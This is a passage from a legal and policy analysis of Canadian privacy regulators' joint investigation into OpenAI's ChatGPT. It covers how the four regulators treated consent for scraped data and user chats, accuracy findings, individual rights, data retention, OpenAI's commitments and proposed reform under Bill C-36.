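However, Scassa blamed the law more than the OPC and saw value in the OPC's pragmatism. By negotiating, the OPC obtained commitments from OpenAI and probably avoided a lawsuit. She also did not think the federal government's previous reform bill, C-27, would have solved the problem. The bill included an exception for legitimate interests but tied it to what people would expect, which would have been awkward to apply to OpenAI.

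### British Columbia and Alberta

The regulators of British Columbia and Alberta said that their statutes did not allow the OPC's reasoning. Both laws specify when a company can infer that someone has consented. One case is when the person voluntarily gave the company the information for the purpose in question, but Louise gave OpenAI no information. Another is when the company notified the person and allowed a reasonable time to object, but OpenAI never notified her. The only other case the regulators considered is enrolment in insurance and similar plans.

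Safeguards cannot make up for this. The two regulators wrote that a company cannot establish consent under these laws by reducing risks or pointing to changes in what society expects. The masking tool would also have processed the post only after OpenAI had collected it. The result would probably be the same if Louise had written the post herself, because she would have given the information to the forum to discuss gardening, not to OpenAI for training.

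The two regulators were less clear about later models. In their analysis, they declined to decide whether models they had not examined met the requirements, but in the joint report's conclusion they wrote that OpenAI's models are based on scraped data for which it "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent". If they are right, better filtering alone will not make this kind of training lawful in either province. OpenAI would have to stop collecting personal information that needs consent, or the legislatures would have to change the law.

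### Quebec

Quebec's privacy law does not cover journalistic, historical or genealogical material that serves to inform the public, and OpenAI argued that this exception applies to training general-purpose AI. The CAI used a test from an earlier Federal Court case, under which journalism aims to inform a community about issues it values, involves some original production, and follows a discipline meant to give an accurate and fair account.

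The CAI accepted that news articles licensed from publishers might qualify for the exception, but refused to extend it to everything on the web. It also found that ChatGPT's answers are not journalism, because the model predicts likely words in response to one person's question, without editorial judgement. The forum post about Louise would almost certainly not qualify either.

OpenAI would therefore need to consider how the post came to be online. In Quebec, a company should normally collect personal information from the person concerned, unless that person agrees to another source. For children under 14, a parent or guardian must consent. OpenAI argued that when someone posts about another person, it can reasonably assume that the other person authorised the post. The CAI replied that OpenAI should look at the context and, if in doubt, leave the information out. Nothing on the forum suggests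 that Louise agreed, so OpenAI should not collect the post.

The CAI might have been more lenient if Louise had written about her own illness. It accepted that people can consent to AI training through a website's terms and privacy policy if these are clear enough. But it faulted OpenAI for failing to document what people had been told when they first provided their information. It recommended that OpenAI check what its sources had told people, and check that those sources do not disclose information about other people without consent.

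OpenAI could review the terms of large websites, but those terms would not show whether Louise had agreed to her neighbour's post, and it could hardly investigate billions of posts one by one. To follow the recommendation in full, it would probably have to leave out most forums and social media, which it says it needs to teach its models how people talk.

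## Canada: chats, accuracy, individual rights and OpenAI's commitments

### Users' chats

The federal, BC and Alberta regulators accepted that using chats for training was proportionate, but found in their joint report that OpenAI needed express consent for it and had not obtained it. Although OpenAI could not have contacted everyone whose name appears on the web, it could easily have asked its own users.

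OpenAI argued that it told users how it used their chats, and that they consented by then typing information into ChatGPT. A notice advised new account holders not to share sensitive information and warned that OpenAI might review their chats and train on them. In the investigators' tests, this notice appeared only once. From April 2024, people could use ChatGPT without an account, but those who did saw the notice only after ChatGPT had answered their first prompt, which might already have described a medical problem.

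The three regulators thought a single warning would not keep sensitive information out of the training data. When ChatGPT came out, many users did not realise that human trainers might read their conversations. OpenAI's filter at the time also left in people's opinions and characteristics, including those of anyone the user had written about.

OpenAI told the regulators that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training by October 2023. This is weak evidence that the rest were content, because users at first had to contact OpenAI to opt out. In April 2023 the company added a setting, but anyone who used it also lost their chat history. OpenAI separated the two choices a year later. The regulators called the earlier design "forced action", a type of deceptive design.

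For later models, the OPC accepted that OpenAI can rely on implied consent, for much the same reasons as with web data. That reasoning is stronger for chats than for the forum post about Louise Roy's illness, because a chat user deals with OpenAI directly.

Quebec's CAI was more lenient about the notice. It first considered the notice inadequate, but accepted it for account holders and app users after OpenAI pointed to an additional pop-up window. It still found that people using the website without an account had learned about training too late.

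The CAI was stricter about ChatGPT's training setting. Since 22 September 2023, Quebec law has required technological services with privacy settings to use the most private option by default. ChatGPT's training setting, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", was on by default.

OpenAI replied that the rule covers settings for sharing information with outsiders, not a company's internal use of it. It cited a Quebec government analysis that describes privacy settings in terms of data sharing. But as the CAI pointed out, the analysis describes them as "primarily" about sharing, which does not exclude other uses. OpenAI also argued that users had activated the setting by clicking "continue" when they signed up. This argument is weaker, because the only alternative to clicking was not using ChatGPT.

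The CAI recommended switching the option off by default. OpenAI's commitments in the joint report do not include this change. The company has a reason to resist it, because it would lose most of its training chats from Quebec if users rarely change the setting.

### Openness about training data

OpenAI's help pages described its training data as publicly available information from the internet, licensed information, and information from users and trainers. The regulators thought a reader would not realise that this could include an old blog or forum post, perhaps one somebody else had written about them. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had no French version of its privacy policy until May 2024.

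OpenAI replied that its descriptions matched those of other leading developers, and that listing sources in detail would be burdensome and of little benefit to individuals. The OPC agreed that OpenAI didn't have to list every source, but wanted a detailed overview of the main categories. OpenAI promised to explain in plain language that it collects blogs and other public posts.

This promise also matters for consent, because the OPC acknowledged that people's expectations of AI training depend on how open developers are. But OpenAI had not yet published some of the explanations when the OPC accepted its reliance on implied consent.

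### Accuracy

PIPEDA requires personal information to be accurate enough for the purpose it is used for. OpenAI described its purpose as producing relevant text by predicting the next word. Almost any fluent answer would be accurate enough for that purpose. The regulators looked instead at what people may use ChatGPT for. Some errors are acceptable in a wedding speech, but a landlord assessing a housing application, as in the hypothetical case of Ana Torres, needs to know whether an accusation is true.

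OpenAI's published tests covered nine subjects, including history, science and code. GPT-4 was about 70 to 80% accurate, and GPT-3.5 was on average 19 percentage points worse. The regulators concluded that between 20 and 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and the subject. OpenAI objected that the tests did not measure overall accuracy or the accuracy of statements about people. The objection was fair, but OpenAI had no better figures. When the regulators asked, it first cited an outside study of how often chatbots invent facts while summarising a document, then confirmed that it had never tested the general accuracy of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's statements about individuals.

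The regulators also tested how well ChatGPT helped users spot mistakes. A permanent line of small grey text at the bottom of the page warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Some answers included advice to check other sources, but later answers in the same conversation might not. In one test, ChatGPT falsely linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when an investigator asked it to confirm. GPT-3.5 never cited sources. GPT-4 cited sources when it searched the web, but it then disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 did when asked the same questions.

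The federal and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules. British Columbia's law is narrower, so its regulator found a violation only where an answer about someone was used in a decision about them or went to another organisation. Quebec's rule applies only when a business uses information to make a decision about someone. Its regulator, the CAI, saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information in this way and made no finding.

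OpenAI has since published tests of its models' statements about people. One, PersonQA, is designed to elicit false answers about individuals without web search. Accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70% across the tested models, with an average of 41%. OpenAI later reported much better results for GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model, which had a hallucination rate of 3.7% when writing biographies without web search and 1.0% with it.

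These results are not directly comparable because the tests differ. PersonQA is meant to be difficult, so it probably understates everyday accuracy. The biographies were of notable people, about whom much has been written, so the newer figures may be a poor guide to accuracy about someone like Ana Torres.

The regulators had recommended that ChatGPT cite a source for every piece of personal information or highlight any that had none. OpenAI offered web search, which does not run for every question, and a link to an article called "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?". The regulators acknowledged that web search "does not fully address our concerns". The OPC still considered the issue conditionally resolved, meaning it accepted OpenAI's changes and promises as a remedy if the company carries them out. The much lower error rates support that decision better than the link does.

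### Access, correction and deletion

All four regulators found that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to see, correct or delete their information.

Account holders could download their data, but some of it came in technical files with names like "model_comparisons.json" that most people would struggle to open or read. The download did not show whether OpenAI had shared the data with anyone or withheld part of it. OpenAI promised a more user-friendly format and clearer instructions for challenging the result.

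It is harder for people to get access to their information in training data. Suppose Louise Roy asks OpenAI what it has collected about her. OpenAI hands over information only if it can link it to her alone, for example through an email address or phone number. If a neighbour's post about her contains neither, and other people share her name, OpenAI would probably tell her only that the name appears in its data. The company explained that the data has no index of people and that a wider search could reveal information about someone else.

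The OPC accepted this limit, partly because such requests are rare and partly because information that OpenAI cannot link to one person may not legally be that person's information. The second reason is less persuasive in Louise's case, because her neighbours could identify her from the post even if OpenAI could not. Few people will ask about data they do not know OpenAI has, so the small number of requests is not very reassuring either.

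ChatGPT generates answers from statistical patterns, so OpenAI cannot correct a false statement by editing a database entry. It may retrain the model on the point or add the person's name to a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from answering questions about them. It can now also prompt ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. For public figures, it can block a single detail and leave the rest available. These measures don't help people when OpenAI cannot verify their link to the information, and the company gave no figures on how many requests fail for that reason.

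Canadian law gives people no explicit right to deletion, but they can withdraw consent, and companies must not keep personal information longer than they need it. OpenAI said it cannot remove one person's data from a trained model. Training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, each step depends on the earlier ones, and OpenAI keeps no record of which data changed which weight. It therefore blocks that person's information from answers and filters it out of future training. OpenAI may refuse to do this if the person is a public figure, which generally means having a Wikipedia page. The regulators did not get enough evidence to judge whether the process works well.

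The OPC and the CAI both treated the problems with individual rights as conditionally resolved.

### Retention and accountability

When the regulators gathered their evidence, OpenAI had no finished policy on how long to keep personal information. It stored chats used for training for up to three years, and kept raw web data for as long as it needed the data to train new models. It argued that researchers need old datasets to repeat experiments, check results and improve filters. The regulators worried about a breach because the raw data may include sites that compile personal details and pages that their owners have since deleted.

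OpenAI has since adopted a formal policy of moving datasets it no longer needs for training into a restricted archive and keeping them as a scientific record. The OPC accepted this for "future datasets collected lawfully", provided that OpenAI keeps them out of model development and regularly reviews whether it still needs them. That acceptance doesn't cover the data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the regulators found OpenAI had collected unlawfully, but none of OpenAI's listed commitments requires it to delete that data.

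The CAI did not accept the archive in its existing form. Quebec businesses must destroy or anonymise information once they have fulfilled the purpose they collected it for. The CAI wrote that if OpenAI wants to keep chats as a scientific record, it must specifically tell users this when it collects the chats.

On accountability, the regulators faulted OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT before measuring the accuracy of its statements about people or setting rules for keeping their data. They quoted a press interview in which an OpenAI cofounder recalled that factuality was the company's biggest concern before the launch, "because the model likes to fabricate things". He said OpenAI went ahead after limited tests suggested the model was somewhat more factual and safer than others.

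OpenAI did not dispute the quotation but objected to the regulators' use of it. The objection has some merit, because the regulators said elsewhere in the joint report that they used media articles only for context. But they did not need the interview, because OpenAI itself had confirmed that it had no accuracy assessment and no finished retention policy.

Diane McLeod, Alberta's commissioner, called OpenAI's approach to privacy "very troubling". She noted in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) that privacy law had applied to Canadian businesses for nearly two decades when ChatGPT came out.

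### The outcomes and OpenAI's commitments

All four regulators considered the complaint well-founded, meaning that OpenAI had broken the law, but they disagreed about whether its changes were enough.

| Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OPC (federal) | Conditionally resolved |
| CAI (Quebec) | Conditionally resolved on appropriate purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness or accuracy |
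| British Columbia | Unresolved, because OpenAI lacks consent for scraped data |
| Alberta | Unresolved, for the same reason |

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, but the CAI's conclusion in the joint report also lists retention.

OpenAI made these commitments:

- **At publication, 6 May 2026:** publish a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices, training data and accuracy, and promote it in the Canadian media.
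- **Within three months, by 6 August 2026:** explain its training sources more fully in its help article, and show people without an account the notice about training before their first prompt.
- **Within six months, by 6 November 2026:** make data exports easier to use and tell people how to challenge them; report on the safeguards for archived datasets; and test a measure that makes ChatGPT refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' children and other minor relatives.
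- **Every quarter until it has met all of these:** send the regulators a report with evidence of its progress.

These commitments are much narrower than the regulators' recommendations. The regulators had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and discussion forums, and to display a permanent, conspicuous warning about sharing sensitive information. OpenAI agreed to neither. The OPC decided that the commitments, together with changes OpenAI had already made, met the intent of the recommendations. It relied most on the masking tool in reaching that decision.

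OpenAI told the Canadian Press that it had published the blog post, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. Outsiders can easily see a new notice on ChatGPT's website, but they may find it hard to check less visible commitments, such as controls on an archive of training data, because OpenAI agreed to send its evidence to the regulators but not to publish it.

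The federal summary states as fact that OpenAI has retired its earlier models and built the current ones with the new safeguards. Alberta's nearly identical text says that OpenAI "has indicated" this. Alberta's wording is more accurate, since the joint report also attributes these claims to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's response and the next steps

OpenAI disagreed with the findings in its submissions to the regulators but was conciliatory in public. Narcity reported that OpenAI spokesperson Shane Bauer described "a collaborative process with the commissioners" and said the company cared deeply about users' privacy. OpenAI had good reason to avoid a public fight because it had secured a conditional resolution from the federal regulator without agreeing to stop training on web data.

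The provincial findings leave OpenAI more exposed to further action. The CAI said it would consider how well OpenAI follows the recommendations when deciding whether to investigate further or issue an order. The most obvious subject for an order is training on chats by default, because OpenAI could comply by changing a setting. The BC and Alberta regulators will help monitor OpenAI's commitments, but even full compliance would not fix the lack of consent they found.

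### The case for a new law

The company, training methods and promises were the same, but there were three different outcomes, which Philippe Dufresne, the federal commissioner, attributed to differences between the laws. Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, also argued that the investigation reinforced the need to modernise those laws. McLeod wants legislators to let AI companies keep developing the technology, but only with safeguards, transparency and accountability.

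The split is a good argument for reform in British Columbia and Alberta, where OpenAI's safeguards did not count towards consent. Legislators could permit training on scraped personal information under conditions, or decide that the ban is correct and give regulators better means to enforce it. The split alone does not show which they should choose. Because of it, though, a company operating across Canada cannot treat the OPC's approval as permission to do the same thing everywhere.

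A new federal law would not remove this problem, because it would not change the provincial laws. The government's Bill C-36 is the third attempt in six years to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, and the new rules would still be based on consent, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). The bill would also let people request deletion of their data, CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026) reported. Applying that right to a trained model would face the technical obstacle OpenAI described, unless blocking the information counts as deletion.

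The bill would move enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner to a new commission. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, objects in its *Fix Bill C-36* campaign that the commission would report to the minister for AI, who is also responsible for attracting foreign investment in the industry. Supporters can reply that the current Commissioner is independent but cannot fine anyone.

Any change is likely to be slow. The House of Commons had not begun debating the bill at second reading by late July 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026). Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that law professor Michael Geist estimates the new law would take effect in about 2030.
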